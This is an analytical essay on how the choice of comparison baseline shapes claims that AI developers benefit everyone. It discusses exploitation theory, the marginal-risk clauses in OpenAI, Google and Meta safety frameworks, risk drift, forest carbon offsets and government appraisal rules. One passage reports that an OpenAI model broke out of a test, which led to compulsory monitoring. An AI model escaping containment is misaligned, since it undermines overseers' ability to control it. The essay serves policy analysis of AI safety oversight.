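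Like Ann, a developer that compares its conduct only with a worse rival's picks one alternative and shows that people do better than they would under it. In the example of the three groups, everyone does better in the developer's world than if the rival wins. But this comparison omits the coordinated course, which would raise the clerk from 45 to 65 and the farmer from 30 to 45. It also omits other ways of dividing the 165 points in the developer's world. If the shareholder gave 15 points to the clerk and 5 to the farmer, the shareholder would have 70, the clerk 60 and the farmer 35, and nobody would be worse off than without advanced AI.

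The developer's comparison is even less demanding than Ann's. Nozick compared ownership with a world in which the land stays open to all, so Ann couldn't defend her fence by saying that a greedier neighbour would have built one. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a world in which nobody builds it, and the clerk and the farmer are worse off than they would be in that world.

Nozick might still have rejected the clerk's complaint. He didn't count losses from ordinary competition, and the clerk loses mainly because AI does his work more cheaply. But that would show only that the developer was entitled to compete. Nozick's condition belongs to a theory of justice, and a company can acquire something justly without benefiting everyone. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* notes, however, that he often wrote of permissibility and legitimacy instead of justice.

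### Deals that leave both sides better off

A developer can reply that it was free to build nothing, so people have little reason to complain that it built something that helps them. Factory owners make the same argument about sweatshops, where workers accept low pay because their other options are worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of her, and it is puzzling how that could be wrong if she agrees to the deal and gains from it.

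Wertheimer called the principle behind this puzzle the nonworseness claim. If it is permissible to withhold a deal, then a deal that both sides consent to and benefit from can't be morally worse than no deal. Guzmán and Munger (2019) reason in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange* that neither side is obliged to benefit the other, so it can't be immoral for them to benefit each other by exchanging. It would also be odd to condemn a firm that pays its workers badly while approving of one that never built a factory and left the same people poorer.

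Wertheimer himself rejected the claim, according to *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, and a rescue case from the philosopher Joe Horton shows why one might. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. Because the sacrifice is so great, you may do nothing. But if you are going to lose your arms anyway, it is wrong to save only one child. An act can therefore be wrong even though it is better for everyone else than something you were free to do. In the same way, a company may be free to stay out of AI and yet act wrongly if it enters and skips a cheap safety measure, even if people are better off than if the company had stayed out.

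*Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* reports that some philosophers think exploitation is wrong because of features that a deal has and a refusal to deal lacks. For example, an employer who uses a worker's desperation to push down her pay treats her unfairly, while a stranger on another continent has no dealings with her. In *Exploitation, Deontological Constraints, and Shareholder Theory*, Hughes argues that anyone who thinks managers should serve their shareholders must accept moral limits of this kind. The shareholder view already assumes that people have duties that don't depend on what would do the most good overall, so its supporters can't dismiss a worker's complaint just because she gained from the deal.

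The nonworseness claim also assumes that withholding the deal is permissible. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians accepts that exploitation may be no worse than neglect, but suggests that neglect may be worse than we thought. If a developer could give poor patients a cure at almost no cost, withholding it may never have been permissible.

The claim still has defenders. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that consent is morally valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of these deals aren't wrong. But this defence is of little use to an AI developer, because the clerk signed no contract with the company that automated his work, and using a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to a risk of catastrophe.

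Perhaps outsiders should allow some wrongful deals. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends this as a reasonable view, since closing a sweatshop could leave its workers with nothing. Similarly, a government might let a developer continue on unfair terms if stopping it would let a worse one take over the market. But a government can often change the terms for everyone. If the law bans the unfair deal and the fair one is still profitable, the factory owner will probably offer the fair one.

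### What developers say a better course would be

Cohen's objection has force against a developer only if there was another arrangement worth comparing. The developers have described one themselves.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure, and closer attention to whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. The passage is about Claude's possible wellbeing, but Anthropic adds that competition, limited time and immature science also affect its efforts to do right by the rest of the world. It calls this a "nonideal environment", takes full responsibility for its actions regardless, and apologises to Claude for any harm it is contributing to unnecessarily. The apology makes sense only if the baseline is more demanding than how another company would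 have treated Claude.

Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that OpenAI had long favoured an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep pace. In November, OpenAI proposed limits on AI's abilities that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI said that its September pause had been costly, and that common standards would let companies be careful without losing ground to rivals (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

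Amodei set out three steps in September. First, every frontier company would open itself to outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Some banks have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working alongside their staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He doesn't think the steps have to happen strictly in that order.

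His November essay proposes making such access a legal requirement, along with four other principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Developers must assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or approved third parties test and audit models, and the authorities can block a model that poses unacceptable risks.
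- Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
- Safety standards rise with capability, and the authorities can stop training or deployment if a developer doesn't meet them.

These proposals describe different worlds. Amodei's principles would slow American companies without pausing them, and they don't bind China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties would be desirable. If it would, the coordinated baseline is much further from the present course than Amodei's legislation implies.

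The proposals also partly serve the companies' interests. A leading company may welcome rules that are expensive for smaller competitors, and it can praise coordination without having to change anything until others agree. But a company that has publicly asked for a slower, shared course can't easily dismiss that course as unrealistic when someone judges its record against it.

### How feasible the alternative has to be

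How feasible a world must be to serve as the baseline depends partly on whose conduct we are judging. Ann could have proposed joint ownership to Ben that afternoon. But a developer can't bring about an international agreement alone, so it can fairly object to being judged against a world that was never available.

Whether an option is feasible shouldn't depend on whether people are willing to take it. A debtor who has the money can't escape his debt by saying he was never going to pay. If all the frontier companies and their governments could have agreed to go slower but chose not to, then slowing down together was feasible for them as a group, even if it was always unlikely. For a single company, it was feasible only to the extent that the company could have persuaded the others.

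Other obstacles would remain even if everyone were willing to slow down. Companies that agree to do so may break competition law, and Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In November 2026, lawyers were advising laboratories on how to reduce the legal risk (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Public support is less of a problem in the US. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, though he thinks overcoming a presidential veto would be hard. Checking what a foreign laboratory does with its computers is difficult even when both governments are sincere.

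When success is uncertain, what people can fairly expect is a serious attempt. Let $k$ be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and suppose that if it fails, the developer's world follows anyway. The clerk's expected result is then

$$65k + 45(1 - k) = 45 + 20k,$$

and the farmer's is $30 + 15k$. If $k$ is 40%, the clerk can expect 53 and the farmer 36, so a developer that never tried has left them 8 and 6 points short. The size of the shortfall depends on how feasible coordination was, so nobody has to decide whether it was simply possible or impossible.

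This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. If failure instead gave the rival an even chance of winning, the clerk's expected result would be 45.5 and the farmer's 30, barely better than if the developer had not tried. A developer can therefore defend its refusal to negotiate by showing that the attempt is dangerous. That may be true of a long pause that one company begins before anyone else agrees. It is hard to see how it could be true of supporting legislation or asking competitors to sign a common standard, because the developer can keep working while it does so.

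### Whether a moralised baseline assumes its conclusion

Critics object that moralised baselines build the disputed conclusion into the comparison. Suppose someone argues that low wages are unjust because they are coercive. If he defines coercion as paying workers less than they are owed, he has assumed the injustice he is trying to prove. Defenders of free markets can make the same mistake in reverse, by defining exchange as voluntary whenever everyone respects existing property rights. Similarly, someone who says that AI harmed the clerk because it left him with less than he was owed still has to explain what he was owed and why.

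She needs a separate argument for that, and the baseline can only reflect its conclusion. A tenant who reclaims her deposit isn't arguing in a circle, because the lease establishes that the landlord owes it. A developer's promises can sometimes establish what it owes in the same way. If a company has said that it will share the gains from AI widely, people can hold it to that without first settling every question of distributive justice. A company's proposals for legislation support a weaker expectation. Amodei's proposed 90-day waiting period commits Anthropic to supporting such a rule, but not to waiting while its competitors carry on.

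Philosophers have also tried to base the baseline on what somebody prevented instead of what people are owed. In one case from the debate over wage labour, a factory owner kidnaps a man, takes him to an island and offers him a badly paid job. A second factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Both may be exploiting him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper kept him from a feasible better situation. On this test, a developer that helped defeat a workable agreement is like the kidnapper, while one that arrived later and supported an agreement is more like the second owner.

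Facts alone can't determine the baseline, though. In the 1920s the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that property owners coerce other people, because the law lets them withhold what others need. By the same reasoning, a man who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say that he has a right to his kidney, which is a moral claim. A developer that justifies itself by comparison with a rival also makes a moral claim, because it assumes that people may expect nothing better from it than the worst that others would do.

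### Ideals that no outcome can meet

If we compare every outcome with what a wiser civilisation would achieve, it may seem that no real outcome could count as a benefit. Some baselines do have this fault. Suppose each of the three groups were owed its best result from any of the five worlds. The shareholder would be owed 90, the clerk 65 and the farmer 45, a total of 200. No world has more than 190 points to divide, so every outcome would leave somebody short.

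People may be owed less than the best imaginable result. One modest principle is that nobody should end up worse off because other people built advanced AI. Under this principle, the baseline is the world without advanced AI. All three groups do better than this baseline under the coordinated course. The developer's world meets it after the transfer of 20 points from the shareholder, who still comes out 10 points ahead.

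An outcome can fall short of a fair baseline without everyone involved having done harm. A doctor in an underfunded hospital may give a patient the only drug available, even though the government could have paid for a better one. The doctor has helped the patient, whose complaint is against the government. A careful AI developer could be in the doctor's position if it did what it could to bring about a better course and others refused, but not if it had helped to block that course.

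The coordinated course would not be best for everybody. A patient with a fatal disease might live if developers hurried and die if they waited two years for safety research. Her claim to be saved is at least as serious as the clerk's claim to his salary. A forecast of total well-being doesn't show how to weigh her claim against other people's claim not to be exposed to a catastrophe. Those who propose the coordinated course as a fair baseline should also address her claim, for example by exempting narrow medical systems from the delay.

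## How the choice of baseline can make almost any outcome a benefit

A patient who would die during a delay in advanced AI is better off without the delay, while a clerk who would lose his job without the delay is better off with it. Someone who can choose which of these worlds to use as the baseline after seeing how things turn out can defend nearly any result as a benefit.

### Choosing the baseline afterwards

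Call a world admissible if the audience would accept it as a fair comparison, and let $Z$ be the set of admissible worlds. Suppose a developer sees the outcome $x$ and then picks its baseline from $Z$. It can truthfully say that $x$ benefits everyone if, and only if,

$$\text{some } z \text{ in } Z \text{ satisfies } w_i(z) < w_i(x) \text{ for every person } i.$$

If such a world exists, the developer names it as the baseline, and every $b_i(x, z)$ is positive. If no such world exists, then whichever world the developer names, at least one person does no better in $x$ than in that world.

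In the example of the three groups, four of the five worlds pass this test, because all three groups do better in each of them than in the rival-first world. The only world that fails is the rival-first world itself, because it is the baseline.

Even that exception disappears if the baseline is a world in which advanced AI kills everyone. Developers themselves say this might happen, so they can hardly call the baseline inadmissible. If that world scores 0 for each group, the rival-first world benefits everyone, by 40, 20 and 10 points, and the reckless rival could claim that its AI had benefited all of humanity.

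If a developer can freely choose the baseline, "Our AI benefited everyone" means only that things could have been worse for each person. A farmer who hears this claim can't tell whether her income has doubled or halved, since the developer would have made it in both cases.

An outcome still fails to benefit everyone if even one person would be no worse off in any admissible world. The catastrophe itself, for example, can't benefit anyone if no admissible world is worse. Suppose the developer's AI helps terrorists kill a thousand people on its launch day, and the catastrophe would have killed everyone that same day. Those thousand are no better off than in the catastrophe, so the developer can say only that it benefited nearly everyone. But this limit holds only if the set of admissible worlds is fixed. If the developer may add a catastrophe that comes a year earlier, the thousand victims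 have gained a year of life by comparison, and the developer can again truthfully say that it benefited everyone.

The trick also depends on treating a possible world as certain. Suppose that without the developer there is a 10% chance that somebody else's AI kills everyone, and a 90% chance that nobody builds advanced AI. On average the clerk would then be at 54 and the farmer at 31.5. In the developer's world they are at 45 and 30, so both lose, even if the developer's own AI carries no risk of catastrophe. All three groups gain in expectation only if the chance of catastrophe without the developer is above 25%. Catastrophe can therefore be a reasonable part of a baseline, but a developer that relies on it has to say how likely it was.

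### The same freedom for critics

Critics can do the reverse and make an outcome count as harming everyone by choosing as the baseline any admissible world that is better for each person. Today's world and the no-AI world both count as harming everyone when compared with the coordinated course. If critics may also imagine a world where AI cures every disease and nobody loses a job, with all three groups at 100, then even the coordinated course counts as harming everyone.

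A critic usually needs much less than this. To refute the claim that an outcome benefits everyone, she only has to find one person who would have done better in some admissible world. She can always do so unless the outcome is the best one for every person, which is true of none of the five worlds. Even under coordination, the shareholder is 10 points worse off than in the developer's world.

Critics can apply the same method to people. Suppose someone founds a careful AI company, and other companies become somewhat more careful because of it. Compared with a career outside AI, his career did some good. Compared with a career spent campaigning successfully for a worldwide ban, it did enormous harm. A critic might choose the second comparison, and it could be fair if he had a real chance of winning such a ban, but otherwise the critic is blaming him for not achieving something that was out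 of his reach.

If a developer and a critic can each choose any baseline, the developer can call today's world a benefit to everyone by comparing it with one where AI has killed us, while the critic can call it a harm to everyone by comparing it with one where AI has already cured us. Both are right relative to their baselines, but we learn nothing about the developer from either comparison.

### Mixing two baselines

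A subtler mistake is to use one baseline for AI's good effects and another for its bad ones. The numbers in this example are invented and are in millions of lives.

| | No advanced AI | A rival builds it | The developer builds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved by cures | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Deaths from misuse | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Net lives saved | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The developer has saved 7 million lives compared with no advanced AI, and 2 million compared with the rival. Either figure is fair if the baseline is stated.

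Suppose the developer's chief executive says, "Our cures saved 10 million people who would have died without AI, and our safeguards prevented a million deaths that our rival would have allowed." Both statements are true, but the first compares the developer's cures with a world without AI, and the second compares its safety record with a world in which the rival builds the AI. A listener who adds the two figures gets 11 million, which is more than either baseline supports.

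The total of 11 million corresponds to a baseline with no cures and 4 million deaths from misuse. In that world, AI is powerful enough to help murderers but useless to doctors, and nobody thinks this is what would have happened.

A critic can make the opposite mistake. She says that the developer's cures saved only a million more people than the rival's would have, and that its AI killed 3 million people who would have survived if there were no AI. That comes to a net loss of 2 million lives, even though the developer's world is better than both the rival's world and the world without AI.

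Mixing baselines is an easier error to make as the list of effects grows. With ten kinds of effect and two baselines, there are 1,024 ways to assign a baseline to each effect, and only two of them use the same baseline throughout. Someone who picks the more flattering baseline for each effect always gets a total at least as high as the better of the two single-baseline totals. She may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it is natural to think of cures as something AI brought about and of misuse as something that would have happened anyway.

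### When two baselines are legitimate

A developer may use both baselines if it keeps them separate. It can argue that if it doesn't build advanced AI, either nobody will or the rival will. In the first case, 7 million more people die than if the developer had built it, and in the second, 2 million more. People are worse off either way, so the developer should build. This dilemma is valid as long as each alternative, judged separately, really is worse than the developer building.

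If the rival would build with probability $q$, the expected gain is

$$2q + 7(1 - q) = 7 - 5q$$

million lives. The gain lies between 2 and 7 million whatever $q$ is, so no forecast about the rival can produce 11 million.

Amodei said in September that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers. This argument compares his company's world with two baselines, a world without AI and a world in which authoritarian powers build it. To complete the argument, he would have to count the harms of AI in the first comparison and the cures that the authoritarian powers' AI would produce in the second.

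The dilemma is harder to sustain for a promise to everyone. In the example of the three groups, the clerk is 15 points worse off in the developer's world than without advanced AI, and 25 points better off than if the rival builds it. The first half of the dilemma therefore fails for him, and he gains in expectation only if the chance that the rival would build is above 37.5%. The farmer loses 5 points or gains 20 in the same comparisons, so that chance must be above 20% for the farmer to gain. The developer would have to argue that the rival is that likely to build, because the dilemma's logic alone doesn't show that everyone benefits.

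A dilemma also has to cover all the alternatives. If developers could have agreed on the coordinated course, "nobody builds it or the rival does" leaves out the alternative that both the clerk and the farmer would have preferred.

### How risk drifts when developers measure against one another

A company that compares each model with its previous one can hide a long decline, because the baseline moves with every release. Companies that use one another's models as baselines can also obscure a decline, even if none of them intends to.

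Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that AI kills everyone, given the models already on the market. Two companies take turns releasing new ones, and both follow the rule that a release may add no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk that exists at the time. After $k$ releases the risk is

$$1\% + 0.2k \text{ percentage points},$$

so ten releases bring it to 3%. Every release satisfied the rule, but the risk has tripled. If the companies had measured from the original 1% instead, the second release would have broken the rule.

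Each step also looks less serious than the one before, because the first adds a fifth to the existing risk and the tenth adds only about 7%. But with 8 billion people alive, every step of 0.2 percentage points adds the same 16 million expected deaths a year.

This can happen even when the companies act carefully and in good faith. Each can report its own contribution honestly, and a regulator who checks the reports one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the rule limits the size of each step but not the number of steps.

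The baseline can also drift in tests of how dangerous a model is. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a dangerous task than a control group without it. Under the definition in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the control group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Suppose 10% of people can complete the task without AI, and each of four successive models raises this by 5 percentage points. Every study that compares a new model with its predecessor will find an uplift of 5 points, but with the fourth model 30% of people can complete the task.

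Meta uses a different baseline elsewhere in the same framework. To decide which catastrophes to plan for, it asks whether people could already cause them with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. In its cyberattack scenarios, it similarly considers whether AI makes an attack much cheaper or quicker than it would be without frontier AI. These baselines stay the same when a competitor releases a model. Meta can reasonably use two baselines, because one helps it choose which dangers to study and the other measures what a particular model adds. But a small uplift over existing models is weak evidence that a model is safe, since the existing models may already be dangerous.

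### What the safety frameworks allow

Several frontier developers have written the comparison with competitors into their safety rules. Anthropic changed its scaling policy in this direction in February 2026, and OpenAI made a similar change in 2025.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards the company needs before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, the section headed "Marginal risk" allows it to lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

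Critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published the updated framework in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The third condition does more to prevent drift than they may have assumed, because two companies that both promise to be stricter than the other can't push each other's safeguards down. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could go down to 61%, but if the rival had adopted the same clause, it couldn't use that change to justify going lower, because it would have to stay above 61%.

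A company that has made no such promise can still lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If a third developer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 30% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could lower its own to 31%. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because OpenAI counts other companies' releases as part of the "baseline risk" when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. After each careless release, it would be comparing itself with a more dangerous world. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it would restore its old safeguards if the other developer's improved.

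Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) takes competitors into account in two places. For misuse, such as help with weapons or hacking, Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that the risk added by releasing its own model "is likely low". For security against theft, it recommends certain levels of protection but may accept less if its protection matches or exceeds what other developers give to similar models.

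Google sets fewer conditions than OpenAI's clause does. It doesn't promise to be stricter than the competitor, and a promise only to match it is easier to abuse. If every company matches the others, any level of security meets the promise, including a very low one. The reasoning about misuse has the same weakness as the reasoning in the example of the five developers, each of which could excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

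However, Google's argument about misuse is narrower than OpenAI's clause, which covers every category that OpenAI's framework tracks, including AI that improves itself. Google doesn't list competitors' models among its considerations when it assesses whether a model might escape control or dangerously speed up AI research. That is sensible, because each model that might escape control adds to the danger, however many others there are.

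Meta has no comparable clause, although it says that it may re-evaluate safeguards as industry practices evolve. In April 2026 it changed its main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. The old wording made it easy to excuse a model by pointing to its competitors, since no model uniquely enables an attack that two models make possible. Under the new wording, both models can count as contributing. But at the same time, Meta relaxed its response to the most dangerous category of models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

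### The case for the clauses

Google argues in its framework that competitors matter because some safeguards lose much of their social value unless everyone uses them. It says its own safeguards would protect society effectively only if all the relevant organisations provided similar protection. Suppose Google's model refuses to explain how a certain toxin works, while anyone can download another model that explains it in full. The refusal hardly slows down a poisoner but hinders a nurse treating the victim, so removing it might do more good than harm.

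Writing the exception down also has some merit. A company that promises never to respond to its competitors may abandon the promise under enough pressure, and outsiders will have had no say in what replaces it. OpenAI has at least committed to specific conditions and to telling the public if it uses the clause.

These are good arguments when a competitor's model is a close substitute and is already available to the people who would misuse it. They are weaker when the competitor could still withdraw its model or repair the safeguards, perhaps under a government order. The nurse's case is then a reason to fix both models.

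OpenAI may also find it hard to satisfy its condition about confirming what a competitor has done. In its November statement about keeping people in control, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If so, it can rarely confirm rigorously that they don't, unless a model is public and outsiders can test it.

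Drift isn't inevitable, either. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had made a new kind of monitoring compulsory in its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI tightened its rules because one of its models had broken out of a test, which suggests that an alarming incident can affect a company more than its competitors' standards do. The company also said in August that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, but in *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, it was still using the framework to classify its new model as critically capable at hacking.

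### Inflated baselines in forest carbon credits

Nobody can yet check an AI developer's baseline against what would have happened otherwise, but researchers have done this for another industry that sells its results as improvements on a baseline.

A forest carbon project earns credits by preventing deforestation and sells them to companies that want to offset their own emissions. Its managers forecast how much forest the area would lose without the project. The number of credits they can sell depends on the difference between this forecast and the actual loss, converted into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose a project forecasts a loss of 500 hectares a year and the area loses 100. It can claim to have saved 400 hectares, but if similar forests nearby lost only 120 without any project, it saved about 20.

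West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate*, used a method called synthetic control to examine 26 projects in six countries on three continents. For each project, they combined several unprotected areas into a composite, chosen to resemble the project area before the project began. They then used what happened in the composite, rather than the original forecast, to estimate what would have happened in the project area without the project.

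Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and those that had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The researchers needed the projects' own baselines to compare the claims with the twins, and 18 of the 26 projects had published enough about theirs, according to Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). The European Forest Institute's *Study finds carbon offset projects are overstating climate impacts* reports that 94% of the credits examined did not perform, so a company that bought a hundred of them to cancel a hundred tonnes of emissions would, on average, have cancelled about six.

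Defenders of the projects objected to both the sample and the method. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) calls the conclusions "patently unreliable". Verra has an interest in the matter because it runs the registry that lists the projects, but some of its points are factual. The registry listed 93 such projects, and Verra says the study left out two of the 26 it claimed to analyse. Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)* adds that the study considered only projects that aim to prevent unplanned deforestation, and that there are several other ways to estimate what would have happened without the projects.

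The objection to the sample limits how far the 94% figure applies, and only a study of all the projects would give the overall rate. But a few dozen projects are enough to show that a baseline can pass an official method and still be badly wrong. The objection to the method is more interesting, because an artificial twin is a baseline too. If the researchers chose areas under less pressure from farmers and loggers than the project areas, they would have underestimated what the projects achieved. Critics as well as sellers can get the result they want by choosing the comparison. West and colleagues did at least use observed deforestation, and they weren't selling credits.

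The study measured how far the baselines were wrong but did not establish why. Project managers might have exaggerated deliberately, or deforestation might have slowed unpredictably across a whole region, leaving many baselines too high. Managers might also have chosen the most favorable of several reasonable methods. Suppose three such methods forecast losses of 100, 200 and 300 hectares, and the true loss without the project would have been 200. A manager who may use any of them will probably choose the third and claim to have saved 100 hectares too many, even though each forecast was made in good faith.

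AI developers have more freedom than these managers. The managers committed to a number before they knew the outcome, and their baselines were still too high. A developer that has named no baseline can wait to choose one until it sees the outcome. A biased choice will also be much harder to detect, because there is no comparable world without advanced AI to serve as the artificial twin.

Inflated baselines do harm beyond the false claims they support. Jones and Lewis (2023), in *Forest carbon offsets are failing*, conclude that offsetting of this kind is making climate change worse, because companies keep emitting in the belief that someone else has compensated for it. According to Mongabay, they also worry that companies will stop paying for forest conservation altogether if they expect accusations of greenwashing. Projects that do protect forests would then lose their funding too.

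## Ways of fixing the baseline in advance

The managers of the forest projects had to name a baseline before they could sell any credits, but many still set it too high. Governments have a similar problem, because officials who propose a railway or a regulation have to show that it would do some good, and they usually want to find that it would. Governments have therefore written rules for choosing and describing the baseline.

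### What governments require

British officials who want to spend public money must follow *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraisal. They compare each option with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue without the proposal. This "does not mean doing nothing", because people, companies and public bodies will go on pursuing their own aims. If officials want to support an industry, any growth the market would have brought anyway is "deadweight". Only growth beyond that, known as "additionality", counts in the proposal's favour.

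Officials also have to describe business as usual fairly, since overestimating its costs and risks makes action look more attractive than it is. A developer that exaggerates how badly a rival would behave makes the same mistake. Officials should usually report each outcome's level as well as its difference from business as usual. In the example of the three groups, a developer could report gains of 50, 25 and 20 points over the rival-first world. The farmer couldn't tell from those figures that the rival-first world would leave her at 10, half of what she has today. She could if the developer listed the levels of 90, 45 and 30 next to the rival-first world's 40, 20 and 10.

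Another requirement is to calculate switching values, the levels that assumptions would have to reach for an option to stop being worth the money. The earlier examples contain several similar figures. For instance, if the alternative to the developer is either the rival or no advanced AI, the clerk gains in expectation only if the chance that the rival would build is above 37.5%. A developer could publish that figure with its claim so that readers could judge whether the rival is that likely to build.

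The Green Book also covers "transformational change", in which effects reinforce themselves and a system starts to behave differently. Officials who expect this must explain their assumptions and support them with evidence. According to the guide, dividing the value of a group of transformational projects among the separate projects is meaningless. By that reasoning, a government could appraise the AI industry as a whole, but one developer couldn't claim a share of the result.

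American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on analysing regulations from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023, but the new version lasted only until February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which is now in force. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues for revising it again. These changes matter little for baselines, because Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, report that the 2003 version and the 2023 draft both use a "no-action" baseline. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) defines such a baseline as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation" and makes its analysts responsible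 for raising questions about it early.

An analyst can follow all these rules and still get the answer she wants. In *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, Whittington warns that analysts may choose a forecast for the result it gives rather than its likelihood. He wants OMB to set common assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and climate for every agency. The equivalent for AI would be a public forecast of incomes and health without advanced AI, which a statistical office could produce and every developer would have to use. Whittington also points out that a study of how a rule affects different income groups needs a baseline for each group. Testing a promise to benefit everyone therefore requires separate baselines for groups such as clerks and farmers, because a forecast of average income is not enough.

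### Why advanced AI has no control group

The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, points out that nobody can know a regulation's actual effects without comparing what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. Evaluators can sometimes observe a good substitute for that second outcome. They might choose 100 villages at random from 200, offer a tutoring programme there, and use the other 100 to estimate how pupils would have done without it. Because the villages are chosen at random, the two groups should be similar on average in every other way. Many evaluators also register in advance which results they will measure, so that they can't switch to more flattering ones later.

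Random assignment works for some uses of AI. A hospital can assign a diagnostic program to half of its wards at random and compare the patients. But researchers can't do this with the world economy, because there is only one. Keeping some people away from the technology wouldn't solve the problem, because other people's use of it would still affect them. Suppose researchers give an AI system to half of a country's accounting firms, and clerks' pay there falls by 5 points. The other firms now have cheaper competitors, so their clerks' pay falls by 4 points. The researchers would find a difference of only 1 point, even though the system lowered pay by 4 or 5 points in both groups. In the extreme case, a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no difference between the groups.

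### Counting only what would not happen anyway

In a series of forum posts about how advanced AI could benefit humanity, a researcher then working at OpenAI stated at the start that his baseline was a world in which he did nothing, and that he wanted to do good compared with that. He expected businesses to look hard for profitable uses of AI and to supply many good things without his help, so he concentrated on benefits that markets would probably not supply.

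He gave several reasons why markets might not deliver some of AI's benefits. A company can't charge everyone who gains when AI helps limit climate change. Poor people can't pay much, so a company may earn more from a minor convenience for the shareholder than from a product that would transform the farmer's life. Customers may also not realize how useful a product is. When a reader pointed out that markets might produce the vast majority of AI's benefits, the researcher agreed and said he was writing only about the rest.

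His baseline makes sense for a philanthropist, who shouldn't pay for things that would happen anyway. It would be a poor test of whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and he didn't propose it as one. OpenAI sells AI, so "what markets would supply" includes its own products. The clerk also loses his income through the market, because AI does his work more cheaply. A test that set aside everything markets do would leave out both his loss and the gains.

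### Four tests for a claim of benefit

Developers don't have to follow appraisal rules when they say that AI benefits people. But anyone can check such a claim against four conditions:

1. The claimant named the baseline before anyone knew the outcome.
2. The claimant measures gains and losses from the same baseline.
3. The baseline doesn't depend on the claimant's own conduct.
4. The claimant would accept the same argument from a rival.

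Naming the baseline in advance stops a developer from waiting to see how things turn out and then choosing a worse world for comparison. Whoever names it has to specify what the baseline world lacks, from what date, and how each group's situation will be measured.

Forecasts go out of date. Suppose a developer forecasts that the farmer would reach 35 without advanced AI, and a drought then lowers scores in her region by 8 points. She ends up at 22, when she would have reached 30 without the drought. Holding the developer to 35 would blame it for the drought. The developer can avoid this by committing to a rule instead of a number, for example that an outside body will correct the forecast for droughts, wars and epidemics that AI didn't cause. The corrected baseline is 27, so AI has still left her 5 points worse off. It could be difficult to decide what AI caused, but at least the outside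 body would decide it instead of the developer.

Requiring one baseline for both gains and losses rules out mixed comparisons, such as comparing cures with a world without AI but safeguards with what a reckless rival would do. Whittington applies the same principle to regulation. He writes that if an agency issues an interim rule and later a stricter final one, it would be a mistake to compare the benefits of the interim rule with the costs of the final one.

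A developer should measure all its effects against the same baseline, even if different effects have different alternatives. Suppose a rival would have found the same cures, but nobody else would have automated the clerk's office. A single world can contain both the rival's cures and the clerk's job, so the developer should measure everything against that world. If it is unsure which of several worlds would have come about, it can weight them by their probability, as long as it uses the same weights for the cures and the jobs.

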